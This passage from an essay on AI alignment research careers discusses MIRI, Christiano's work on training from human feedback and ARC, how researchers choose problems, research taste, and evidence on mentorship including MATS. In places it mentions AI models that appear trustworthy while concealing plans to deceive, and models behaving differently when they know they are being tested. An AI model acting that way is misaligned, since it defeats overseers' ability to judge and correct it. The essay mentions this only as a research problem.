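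Other mathematicians can check the theorem, but that won't tell them whether the theory will ever help anyone align an advanced AI system. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. MIRI's researchers also developed new theories of how agents should make decisions when others can predict their choices. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he was deeply sceptical of such abstract work because he saw alignment as a machine learning problem that people could not solve without studying real machine learning systems. Someone who expects advanced AI to work very differently from today's language models has more reason to value a general theory.

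In 2017 MIRI shifted its main effort to new research directions that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was not referring to MIRI's earlier mathematical work, and the agent foundations team stayed the same size over the next two years. But MIRI later said that the whole field, including itself, had made little progress compared with what the problem was likely to require.

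MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned towards raising awareness and studying governance in 2023 (MIRI, 2024). Its leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time. They had also become somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI, because the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI's leaders expected. Not everyone at MIRI agreed. Lisa Thiergart thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that it should hire more people to do experiments.

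Soares and Yudkowsky had by then concluded that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. If they are right, even someone as gifted as Terence Tao is not intelligent enough for the work. They would prefer to find ways to enhance human intelligence first and let the smarter people who result work on the problem.

The commenter who mentioned the ether thought this was too pessimistic, estimating that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, many of whom shared the same background assumptions. Their lack of success is therefore weaker evidence than 20 independent failures would be. The commenter also pointed out that major conceptual advances can look like one person "doing some weird thing over there" until other people suddenly understand them. Some great discoveries did look like that at first, but many failed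 projects do too.

### Christiano and training from human feedback

Christiano's career allows a rough comparison of two research directions, because he worked in both. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, states in its web profile *Paul Christiano* that he ran OpenAI's language model alignment team and led the research for *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. The 2017 paper described a way to train an AI system on a goal that people can recognise but cannot easily write down.

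In the original experiments, the system played video games or moved simulated robots, and a person compared pairs of short clips of its behaviour. A second neural network, called a reward model, learned to give each clip a score that would predict the person's choices. If clips A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

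If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that the person will choose A about 73% of the time. If people keep choosing B, training raises B's score relative to A's. The main system then learns to get high scores from the reward model, so a person has to judge only a small fraction of what it does. For a chatbot, people compare written answers instead of clips.

Few ideas from alignment research have spread as widely as this method. By 2023 the leading AI companies were using it, or variants of it, to train models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Researchers could see within days whether people preferred the new answers, and a company could sell the result.

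Whether the direction will succeed at its most important task is still in dispute. The method relies on people being able to tell good behaviour from bad. Aschenbrenner described a future model that designs a new AI system in hundreds of thousands of lines of code, with a safety technique too complicated for any person to evaluate. People could reward the model for seeming trustworthy but could not tell whether it was. He reported that everyone working on the method recognised this weakness, and that the main plan was to use AI systems to help people supervise stronger ones. He considered this the closest thing the field had to a plausible plan, but thought it embarrassing that there was nothing better.

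### Christiano and heuristic arguments

Christiano later founded ARC and turned to a research direction that companies do not yet use. It starts from heuristic arguments, which mathematicians often find convincing although they prove nothing. For example, about one in 21 whole numbers near a billion is prime. If $n$ and $n+2$ were prime independently, both would be prime for about one in $21^2$, or roughly 440, values of $n$. The real figure is closer to one in 325. Most of the difference comes from structure that the simple argument ignores, such as the fact that $n+2$ is odd whenever $n$ is. The estimate improves once someone points out this structure.

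ARC wants to do something similar for neural networks. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simplified example. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when a model's output meets three conditions, each of which is met one time in a million. If an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating that directly would take about $10^{18}$ trials, while estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about 3 million in total. In a real model, the structure would be too complicated for a person to understand, so an algorithm would have to find and use it.

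In 2023 Aschenbrenner described Christiano as the most respected alignment researcher in most circles, but was very sceptical of this work. Nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often with crude tricks, and he expected alignment to progress the same way. But trial and error works well for making models more capable because researchers can measure capability, while ARC is trying to prevent rare failures that might never appear in a test. He was right, though, that ARC had no method that worked on the systems companies were building, and it still has none.

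More specifically, Matolcsi could not see how ARC would separate the facts about a model that it could accept without further explanation from those it could not. A language model given "Barack" is likely to continue with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training data, and nothing inside the model can explain why a man of that name became president. ARC would have to accept some facts of this kind. But it could not accept "the model behaves well when asked" in the same way, because the good behaviour might conceal a plan to deceive people. Matolcsi's former colleagues usually put the full plan's chance of success at 10–20%, and he thought it was much lower.

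In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that the plan had since changed. ARC now expects to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system and to take as given only facts about the data that come from outside it. This position is bolder than the old one and easier to prove wrong. In 2025, for example, ARC might have accepted as a brute fact that a chess-playing network becomes much less likely to win after losing its queen. It now thinks an algorithm should be able to calculate the network's chance of winning from its weights, more accurately than someone could estimate it by playing out a set of games.

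Setting a concrete target seems to have helped ARC. In 2022 it introduced the basic algorithm behind its latest result, but it says it found the details that made the algorithm accurate only after deciding to focus on beating random sampling. ARC says it has since extended the approach to other problems and launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. These algorithms use fewer arithmetic operations than sampling but often take longer to run because nobody has yet adapted them to the hardware. ARC also used its estimates to train one small network to imitate another, though with no better results than ordinary training.

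The rest of the plan is much less developed. A researcher at ARC, giving a personal view in 2026, said that besides good estimates for random networks, the programme would need to detect structure as a network learns, deal with real data, and define the behaviour that developers should reward. It might also include a way to recognise when a model gives a good-looking answer for the wrong reason, but the researcher could not explain how this would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could.

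Companies adopted one of Christiano's ideas and not the other, and his ability cannot explain the difference. Training from human feedback could be tested quickly and used immediately. His later programme addresses a danger that people may be unable to judge from a model's answers, so it takes longer to test and has no commercial use in the meantime. If that danger proves decisive, the later programme could matter more.

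### How soon a failing direction can be recognised

The best early evidence of whether a research direction will work comes from a step it cannot succeed without. For ARC, that step is extending its methods from random networks to trained ones. A researcher at ARC wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it in an estimate. Success on simple examples would be a big win, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Christiano estimated that ARC could learn within 6 to 12 months that its central bet is wrong.

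Suppose, to use invented figures, that the full plan has a 10% chance of working. Suppose also that ARC has an 80% chance of finding a good method for small trained networks within a year if the plan can work, and a 20% chance if it cannot. A year without such a method should then lower the plan's chance of working from 10% to about 3%. Finding one should raise it to about 31%, a large improvement that would still leave the plan more likely to fail than to succeed.

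A vaguer programme is harder to give up on. Suppose its chance of working is also 10%, but each year it has a 25% chance of producing an impressive result if it will eventually work and a 20% chance if it won't. After five years without such a result, its chance of working is still about 7%. A gifted researcher could spend much of a career on it without learning whether it was a mistake.

Researchers can test training from human feedback much sooner. They can train a model on the approval of people who know little about a subject and then ask experts to grade its answers. If the answers become more convincing to the first group without becoming more accurate, the method is already failing on a small scale. Good results would be less informative, because experts can still recognise wrong answers in this test, but there may be no experts who can recognise a superintelligence's wrong answers.

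MIRI's leaders lost hope in their 2017 push after about three years. They based this judgement on experience that outsiders lacked, but another group might have continued. Agent foundations is even harder to rule out, because its supporters do not expect it to improve current models and can always hope for a sudden conceptual advance. They could make it easier to assess by saying in advance which question about real AI systems the theory should help answer, and by when.

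## Choosing the problem

Problem selection, the choice of a specific question within a research direction, is a separate skill from answering the question, and many gifted people have had little practice at it. Two people on the same interpretability team, who share its assumptions about what would make AI safe, can spend a year on different questions, one of which may turn out to be worth ten times as much as the other.

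Olympiad organisers choose the problems for their contestants, and university teachers often choose them for their students. According to ASEE Prism's *We’re Teaching Problem-Solving All Wrong*, engineering exercises usually state the goal, supply the necessary information and indicate which concepts apply. A student may solve thousands of these exercises before having to decide whether a question is worth asking.

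### Hamming's test of an important problem

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who had spent thirty years at Bell Labs, gave a talk in 1986 about why so few scientists make significant contributions. In the talk, reprinted as *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 2008), he describes eating lunch with the lab's chemists and asking them what the important problems in their field were. A week or so later he asked which of those problems they were working on, and then why they were working on anything else, after which they stopped welcoming him at the table.

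One of the chemists, Dave McCall, told Hamming months later that he had thought about the question all summer and found it worthwhile, though he had not changed his research. McCall went on to head his department and join the National Academy of Engineering, and Hamming never heard of the others again. The story is weak evidence, because McCall kept the same research and so a better choice of problem cannot explain his success.

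Hamming considered a problem important only if "you have a reasonable attack", however large its consequences. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would all have had enormous consequences, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on them because nobody could see how to start. He did not think scientists should forget problems they could not yet attack. He said the best scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind while they look for an attack, and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them.

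Hamming's test counts a problem as important only if there is a reasonable way to approach it. He was advising individuals on where to spend their time, not ranking dangers, so aligning a superintelligence might not yet count as important, even though a superintelligence could kill everyone. The test is harder to apply in a young field, where somebody has to invent the approach. Aaronson's search for problems that suit a theorist is largely a search for an approach. Some alignment researchers deliberately pick a question that would be easy if they understood the subject, and use their failure to find out what they are missing. ARC's work on random networks resembles this, since anyone who fully understood how weights produce behaviour could estimate a network's average output without running it.

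Hamming's advice can also encourage the drift towards easy work that worries Wentworth, because an easy problem always has an attack. *Research Hamming Questions*, a set of prompts for researchers, notes that people who lack iron sometimes crave ice, which contains none. Similarly, a field may pursue work that only appears to address its main problem, so researchers should ask where theirs might be doing this.

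Hamming did not think exceptional intelligence was necessary for great research. Bill Pfann, who developed zone melting, a way of purifying the materials in transistors, came to him with a vague idea and, in Hamming's judgement, not much mathematics. Hamming showed him how to do the calculations by computer, and Pfann went on to win the main prizes in his field. Hamming also thought that fame could make scientists choose problems badly. His example was Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and then found it hard to work on small problems, even though these often lead to great results. If Hamming was right, a Fields medallist with a $10 million contract might feel obliged to start with the most ambitious version of the alignment problem.

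### Feasibility and gain in knowledge

Hamming's test is close to a yes-or-no question, but researchers usually have several problems they could attack, some much harder than others. In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem* (Alon, 2009), the biologist Uri Alon suggests plotting them by feasibility and by interest, which he measures by how much the solution would add to knowledge. A problem is a poor choice if another one is both easier and more informative. Among the problems that remain, the more informative ones are also harder.

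How hard a problem a person should choose depends on their career stage. *How to develop a research question, Part II* (Wilke, 2014) explains that easy problems with a small gain suit beginners. They give a new student a finished result and some confidence, and the student can then try something harder. An eminent newcomer to AI safety is in an awkward position because they are a beginner in the subject but both expect and are under pressure to produce a major result.

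New students and postdocs in Alon's lab must spend three months reading, discussing and planning before they commit to a problem. Alon reasons that a typical project takes years even when it looks as if it will take months, so a week spent choosing can save months or years later. Colbourn's shortest contract lasts only three months, so a fellow on it who followed this rule would have no time left to work on the problem.

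Alon also complains that scientists rarely discuss openly how to choose a problem. They expect students to be clever enough to work it out by watching their teachers, and many students end up choosing whatever a prestigious journal will publish. He offers no data for his rules, which come from his experience running a lab. But a student can try them without being sure they work, since three months is a small part of a four-year project.

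### Likelihood of success and impact

Michael Fischbach, a bioengineer at Stanford, and his mentor, the late Christopher Walsh, developed a more systematic method and turned it into a course (Stanford News' *How to pick* (2024)). Researchers using it compare projects by how likely they are to succeed and how much impact they would have if they did. Fischbach also advises researchers to explore several ideas before becoming attached to one, to decide early which parts of a project they are willing to change, and to look for "killer experiments" that quickly show whether to continue (Night Science's *Michael Fischbach and the scientific decision tree* (2024)).

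Time matters too, because a researcher who finishes early can start something else. If a project has probability $p$ of success, is worth $V$ if it succeeds, and takes $T$ months, its expected value per month is

$$\frac{p \times V}{T}$$

One hypothetical safety project is a general lie detector, which would read a language model's internal activity and show whether the model believes what it is writing. A second, less impressive project would check whether a deception test that companies already use still works when a model knows it is being tested.

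| | Lie detector | Check of an existing test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 5% | 60% |
| Value if it succeeds | 100 | 5 |
| Duration | 24 months | 4 months |
| Expected value | 5 | 3 |
| Expected value per month | 0.21 | 0.75 |

The lie detector has the higher total expected value, but the check has about 3.6 times as much per month. Even someone with twice the usual chance of building the lie detector would produce an expected 0.42 a month, less than an ordinary researcher who chose the check.

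The answer changes for someone with a very unusual advantage. A person with a 35% chance of building the lie detector should choose that, because the attempt is worth about 1.46 a month, while the check is worth only 1.25 even if success is certain. Brilliant people can therefore be right to attempt things that would waste almost anyone else's time, but only if their advantage on that particular problem is large.

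A killer experiment can also reverse the comparison. Say that a two-month trial on a small model always gives an encouraging result if the full lie detector can work, and does so 15% of the time if it cannot. The researcher stops after a discouraging result. They then continue in about 19% of cases, and spend an average of 6.2 months on the project instead of 24. Its expected value per month rises from 0.21 to 0.80, slightly above the check's. (This assumes that a researcher who stops early has other equally good projects to move to.)

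Nobody knows the real numbers. If the lie detector were worth 400 instead of 100, it would be the better choice even without an early trial, and AI safety researchers disagree about the value of projects by far more than a factor of four. The calculation is still useful because two people can use it to find out whether they disagree about the chance of success, the value or the time. They can sometimes settle disagreements about the chance of success or the time with a short experiment.

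### How often scientists take risks, and whether it pays

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013 preprint; revised version in *American Sociological Review*, 2015) measured how scientists choose problems in practice. It used millions of biomedical chemistry abstracts to build a network in which two chemicals are linked if a paper has connected them. A cautious paper studies a link already in the network, while a riskier one introduces a new chemical or connects two known chemicals for the first time, perhaps from areas that had little to do with each other.

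More than 60% of the papers made no new connection. The mix of strategies stayed stable over the decades, even though growing chemical knowledge gave scientists many more connections to try. Papers that took risks were more likely to have a high impact, but on average the extra reward did not make up for the greater chance of failure. Foster and his colleagues also studied winners of major prizes and concluded that the risks scientists did take were best explained as occasional gambles on extraordinary success.

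These findings suggest that caution is often a sensible career choice, for highly able people as much as for anyone else. But it may be bad for the field. If ten people each try a different long shot and one succeeds, everyone can use the result, while the other nine may have little to put in a job application. A funder who wants gifted people to attempt risky safety problems may have to promise not to deny them their next grant because of an honest failure.

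An important limitation of the study is that the researchers had to infer the risk of failure. They couldn't count failures because projects that produce no paper don't appear in a database of abstracts. The balance may also differ in AI safety, where people can publish a negative result on a forum within days.

### What research taste consists of

Research taste is the ability to judge in advance which questions and experiments will prove worthwhile. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has supervised many newcomers, applies the term both to the initial choice of problem and to the many later decisions that have no obvious right answer. If a model fails on one odd type of question, for example, the researcher has to decide whether the failure is a programming error, a distraction or the most interesting thing in the data. They also have to recognise when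 an experiment will be inconclusive whatever its result.

Taste in choosing problems is partly gut feeling, but it also depends on knowing a field's concepts well enough to reason about unfamiliar cases. A newcomer to language models will lack that knowledge, even with excellent judgement about number theory. Taste therefore probably transfers less well between fields than reasoning ability does, and this may be one cause of the pivot penalty.

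Nanda thinks talent matters but research taste is mostly learned. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025), he says few people are good at strategic decisions when they start doing research. He says the best way to improve is to try things, predict what will happen, see which predictions were right and repeat. A mentor can speed this up by providing "supervised data", meaning examples of decisions with an experienced person's answers.

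People can learn some parts of taste much faster than others. A researcher who predicts the result of one small experiment each working day gets more than 200 corrections a year. A researcher whose projects last six months learns only twice a year whether the choice of problem was good, and luck affects each outcome. Even after ten projects, which take five years, a researcher may not know how well they choose problems. Someone who picks problems that work out 30% of the time has about a 38% chance of two or fewer successes in ten, while someone whose problems work out 15% of the time has about a 46% chance of two or more.

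High intelligence might help a person learn more from each correction, but only if there are corrections to learn from. On questions about superintelligence, researchers can often only compare their judgement with other people's.

### How far experts agree about safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examines whether AI models can judge proposals for safety research. The study first collected experienced researchers' opinions for comparison, and the researchers disagreed far more than one might expect.

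They made the comparison set in four steps:

1. They took 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, and had a model infer questions that might have prompted them. After they had discarded some questions and added others, the model wrote 135 new proposals in response to 45 questions.
2. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, gave the new proposals scores from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four people scored each proposal.
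3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and his colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They also stopped any one proposal from appearing in more than ten pairs.

This left 92 pairs, and the confident researcher's preference counted as the right answer for each. The estimate of human performance came from the researchers who had scored the same proposals but had not taken part in the confident researcher's discussion. Leaving out ties, their scores matched the confident researcher's preference 77% of the time.

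So 77% is the rate of agreement on unusually clear cases. When Baig and colleagues compared the researchers' original scores for proposals written in response to the same question, without selecting for confidence, agreement was only 53%, about what chance would produce. Discussion alone did not help, and agreement afterwards was 49%. It rose to 68% only among judgements where a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion.

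If one proposal in each pair is in fact better, and two researchers are each right with probability $q$, independently of each other, they agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Agreement of 77% then corresponds to each being right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% to about 62%. Researchers who share a mistaken assumption would agree more often without being right more often, so the true accuracy could be lower. Nobody carried out the projects to see which were worth doing.

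In the recorded discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. These are real differences in research judgement. But more time would have helped in the 17% of cases where somebody had misread the proposal and the 9% where somebody did not know about relevant earlier work. A commenter on the forum post announcing *TASTE* calculated that reading and discussion together took only about ten minutes per proposal. The results therefore measure agreement after a quick look, and researchers might agree more after the three months that Alon recommends.

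The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the chosen answers 60% of the time, and no other model did detectably better than chance. Even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, since random guesses on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials. The models did poorly partly because they overrated proposals that closely answered the original question, despite instructions not to.

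### Choosing experiments within a problem

AI models do much better when someone else supplies the problem and a way to score the answer. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 24 human experts and 20 AI models open-ended tasks in AI development, such as choosing data to train a language model on. Participants only described the experiments they wanted, and the same AI system wrote the code and ran the experiments for everyone, so that programming skill would not affect the result. Each participant could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip.

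Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste by how much of that time a participant needed to reach a given score. If one person needs 20 hours and another needs 40, the first has twice the taste on that task. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, did 2.3 times as well as the best human attempts, though with only eight tasks the plausible range runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, so the finding does not cover problems without them.

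Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar gap in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points partly the other way. It compares proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026, and the models matched the broad directions better than the specific approaches. But a proposal that nobody pursued could still be good, so this comparison measures how well models predict research trends more than their taste in problems.

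These results are about AI systems, and the same skills may be related differently in people. But they do show that being good at designing experiments and being good at choosing questions don't always go together. A gifted newcomer who quickly becomes excellent at running experiments on a problem a colleague chose has not yet shown that they could set a team's direction.

### How much researchers differ in taste

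The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has estimated how much researchers' taste in choosing experiments varies. In its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a median researcher would need about 3.7 times as many experiments as the best researchers to make the same progress.

If the best researchers are about three standard deviations above the median, as the model assumes, each standard deviation of taste multiplies the value of a person's experiments by $3.7^{1/3}$, or about 1.55. The earlier example assumed a similar increase, 50%, for each of Shockley's eight factors. Taste alone would therefore make the best researchers several times as productive as ordinary ones, but not hundreds of times.

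The evidence for the estimate is weak. It relies on judgement, including the opinions of researchers at AI companies about how much faster work would go if the best people replaced typical ones. Nobody measured this by giving both groups the same problems, and colleagues may overrate someone whose famous success was partly luck. The estimate is also for research that makes AI more capable, where a team can usually tell within weeks whether an experiment helped.

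The estimate also depends on which labs are compared. Forecasters who discussed the group's earlier survey quoted a gain of about 6.25 times for a lab staffed entirely by top researchers over one staffed entirely by median researchers, and about 2.5 times over a real lab, which already employs some top researchers. These averages may understate what one person with excellent taste can do, because that person can choose problems for dozens of colleagues as well as for themselves. Someone with great authority and poor taste can waste just as many people's time.

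### Whether general ability predicts taste

No published study seems to have tested whether general ability predicts research taste in AI safety. Such a study would need to give researchers a reasoning test, ask them to choose between projects or predict results, and later check how the projects turned out. It would also need to account for experience, since among equally able researchers, those who have read more papers will make better predictions.

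Research on scientists in general gives some reason to expect that gifted people choose better problems. People with high Olympiad scores write papers that receive more citations than those of lower scorers, which probably wouldn't happen if they tended to choose worse problems. But the link could be weak. High scorers might be no better than anyone else at choosing problems and just solve more of them, or they might get better advice because their scores got them into better universities.

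The closest data from AI safety come from *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, MATS's May 2026 analysis of its own admissions. During selection for the summer programme, 393 applicants for experimental research took a test of research taste in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. The correlation between their scores and a composite rating of their research experience, technical skills and soft skills was only 0.03.

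Selection could have weakened this correlation, because applicants generally had to do well on the composite to reach that stage. But if roughly the top quarter of applicants got through, selection would reduce a true correlation of 0.3 only to about 0.16. With 393 people, the result is compatible with correlations from about −0.07 to 0.13, so the test and the composite probably measure different things. However, the composite, which an AI model calculated from people's applications, gives much more weight to research experience than to mathematics. It therefore isn't a measure of general ability, and someone brilliant with no relevant experience could score poorly.

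Mentors ranked the applicants they wanted, and the taste test was modestly useful for predicting whom they ranked. A ranked applicant had outscored an unranked one about 63% of the time, almost the same as for the composite. Of those in the test's top category, 47% made at least one mentor's list, compared with 12% in the bottom category. Adding the test to the composite improved predictions slightly, but the improvement could have been due to chance (MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*). These results show only whom mentors wanted to work with, since the programme had just begun and nobody yet knew who would do good research.

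In three successive earlier MATS programmes, scores on a timed programming test predicted who got in, but their correlation with mentors' later assessments was between −0.18 and 0.02 (MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*). Range restriction may explain much of this, because MATS had used the test to choose the participants. Among people who have already passed such a test, a higher score seems to do little to predict who will impress a mentor, though this does not show that programming ability is unimportant.

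Applicants can also score well on a written test of taste by misusing AI tools. The 24 applicants MATS flagged for such misuse scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the 64.4 average in the top category. An employer could instead ask a candidate to choose a small project, predict its first results and then carry it out. That would take weeks, but it would test the candidate's judgement against actual results.

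## Mentorship and supervision

A newcomer who cannot yet judge which problems are worthwhile can rely on a mentor's judgement. Papers are a poor substitute because they mostly describe work that succeeded, while a mentor may also know which ideas others abandoned and why. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said on the podcast Into AI Safety that people in the field's shared offices hear a lot that nobody publishes, partly because researchers worry about how their honest opinions would look in public.

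Mentors can also tell when to abandon a project. Suppose a quarter of a student's ideas would work, so on average three fail before the first succeeds. A student who takes six months to recognise each failure loses 18 months. If a mentor can recognise each one after six weeks, the student loses four and a half months.

Standards of evidence are hard to learn from finished papers. A student might train a program to detect lies from a language model's internal activity and find that it is right 95% of the time. Someone who has seen such results before would ask whether the lies in the data were longer than the true statements, in which case the program might be detecting length.

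Finally, mentors know people, and a mentor's letter can help a newcomer, as it seemed to help the PhD applicants who wanted to change subject. But one mentor may not supply everything. In *How Mentoring Networks Shape Early-Career Grant Success*, Setiono, Ho and Lambert (2026) studied biomedical researchers with career-development grants. Those researchers linked their research mentors with publications and grants, but more often got career help and personal support from other people.

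### Mathematics students in Nazi Germany

Good mentors attract good students, so their students' success is weak evidence that mentoring works. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, studied students who lost good professors for reasons unrelated to the students' ability. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, to which most professors belonged. By the end of 1934, 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors had lost their posts, including von Neumann. They had produced almost half of the profession's output, measured by citations.

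Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematics professors and Berlin lost 5 of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. When the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert how mathematics in Göttingen was faring without its Jewish influence, Hilbert answered that there was really no mathematics there any more.

Waldinger rated each professor by the citations to their papers from 1925 to 1932, and each department by its professors' average rating. A department with professors rated 1, 2 and 6 would average 3. Losing the best professor would cut the average to 1.5, while losing the weakest would raise it to 4. He then used data on 690 people who earned mathematics PhDs in Germany between 1923 and 1938 to compare how students' results changed in departments that the dismissals had affected differently.

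| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of raising faculty quality by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 points higher |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 points higher |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | 16 points higher |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | 6.3 more |

These are large effects for such a selected group, since only about 8% of mathematics students took a PhD. For a rough comparison, scoring one standard deviation higher at the Olympiad was associated with an 11 percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate. The outcomes are different, but the quality of a student's teachers may matter about as much as a large difference in teenage ability.

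Selection explains much less here than in an ordinary comparison of universities. Waldinger compared each department with itself over time, so the result could not arise just because Göttingen always attracted the best students. Selection could still have played some part after 1933, because German students often changed university and the best may have avoided the weakened departments. That would make the loss of professors look more harmful than it was. The data also omit students who gave up before finishing. Excluding Jewish students, whom the Nazis were also persecuting, did not change the results.

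Besides removing good teaching, the dismissals interrupted supervision and took away people who could have recommended a student for a job. Disruption alone probably doesn't explain the results, because some departments lost professors who were weaker than average. Inside Higher Ed reported that Waldinger had also ruled out the larger number of students per professor as an explanation. But he measured the quality of whole departments, so the benefit may have come partly from professors other than a student's own supervisor.

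Waldinger's findings count against Colbourn's expectation that very clever people would need little supervision, at least when those people are students. Colbourn may be closer to the truth about established scientists. *Peer Effects in Science*, a companion study, found that the quality of professors' local departments did not affect their productivity, although the quality of their co-authors did. Those professors already knew their subject and had contacts elsewhere. A Fields medallist who moves to AI safety lacks both at first, and in that respect is more like a student.

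### Mentors who later won prizes

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi studied 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (2020). They had no event like the dismissals to separate the effect of good mentoring from that of good students, so they matched each scientist who would later win a prize with others who had similar records in every year until the prize. They matched on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and the rank of their university, and counted only the prizewinner's students who had graduated before the prize. Mentors who looked equally good at the time should have attracted equally promising students.

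The future prizewinners' students were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize and 4.4 times as likely to join the US National Academy of Sciences. The ratios were about the same for students who had graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as the students' citations and number of co-authors, the ratios fell to 2.1 and 1.4. The adjusted ratios could be too low, because a good mentor may be the reason a student's work is well cited.

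Ma and colleagues checked whether the future prizewinners' students and the other students were equally able. Both groups went to a similar mix of universities for their first jobs, and their IQs did not differ significantly among those with available scores. The future prizewinners' students had fewer citations than the others for about ten years after graduation, and then overtook them. These findings make it less likely that the prizewinners had just picked the students who looked strongest.

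Still, the researchers could match only on what they could measure. The most perceptive students might have recognized an unusually good professor before the citations showed it, and chosen to work with that professor. Prizes also depend on nominations, and a famous mentor can nominate former students. The study is therefore weaker evidence than Waldinger's that mentors improve their students' research, though it covers more fields and a more recent period.

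Protégés did best when they worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote few papers with them. Protégés who wrote every paper with their mentor had about 78% lower odds of winning a prize than those who wrote none with them, by the more cautious of two estimates in the paper. Ma and colleagues think good mentors pass on what the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman called "tacit information", such as how to choose a problem or present a result, which a protégé can use on a new topic.

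Career length may explain part of this pattern. Suppose two students each write ten papers with their mentor. One then leaves research, so the mentor is a co-author on 100% of that person's papers. The other writes 90 more without the mentor, which lowers the share to 10%, and has had far more time to win a prize. Confident or exceptionally able people may also be more willing to leave their mentor's topic. So the finding does not show that a beginner should leave their mentor's topic early.

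People who change fields may have an advantage if they find a second mentor. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) examined 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained with one mentor as graduate students and another as postdocs. The postdoctoral mentor mattered more to their success than the graduate mentor, and those who combined the ideas of both tended to do better.

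### MATS and its graduates

AI safety has no study like Waldinger's. Most of the available figures come from MATS, whose summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks. Fellows worked in Berkeley, in London or remotely under a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the UK's AI Security Institute. Each received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing, meals and travel. Each also had a research manager, who helped with their project and introduced them to people other than their mentor.

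Before that programme, MATS reported that it had hosted 446 fellows in four years, who had co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations. About 80% of its alumni were working in AI safety or security, and around 10% had co-founded an organisation in the field.

Among alumni who answered a 2024 MATS survey, 49% were working or interning in alignment or related research, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. 68% had published something on alignment, most often a post on the forum LessWrong. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. This suggests that the recognition may help nearly as much as the training, at least in getting a job.

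Nobody knows what the same people would have done without MATS. As yams and colleagues explained, the programme was too short to turn a beginner into a researcher, so MATS preferred applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there". Some would have joined the field anyway. When MATS asked fellows from winter 2023–24 what they might have done instead, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% the same with one. Only 21% mentioned a job at a technology company outside alignment. (They could give more than one answer.)

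Mentors may also be too optimistic about their fellows. That same winter, mentors told MATS that 77% of the fellows they evaluated could publish a paper at a top conference. In the 2025 survey, about half of the 43 respondents from cohorts around that time reported having done so, even though successful alumni were probably more likely to reply.

A fairer test would compare applicants who received offers with those who nearly did. In 2026 MATS made offers to 126 applicants and put 63 on a waiting list. If it tracked both groups for several years, it could see how much difference an offer made. With only one year's applicants, it could detect only a difference of about 15 percentage points or more, so it would need to combine applicants from several years. It would also have to account for mentors having ranked the applicants who received offers higher.

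Other programmes publish less. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* notes that BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, advertises that 25% of its graduates reach "impactful roles" within six months but doesn't define the term. AI Safety Camp, which is much cheaper, was the only programme in the comparison to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full.

### Why employers want a trusted reference

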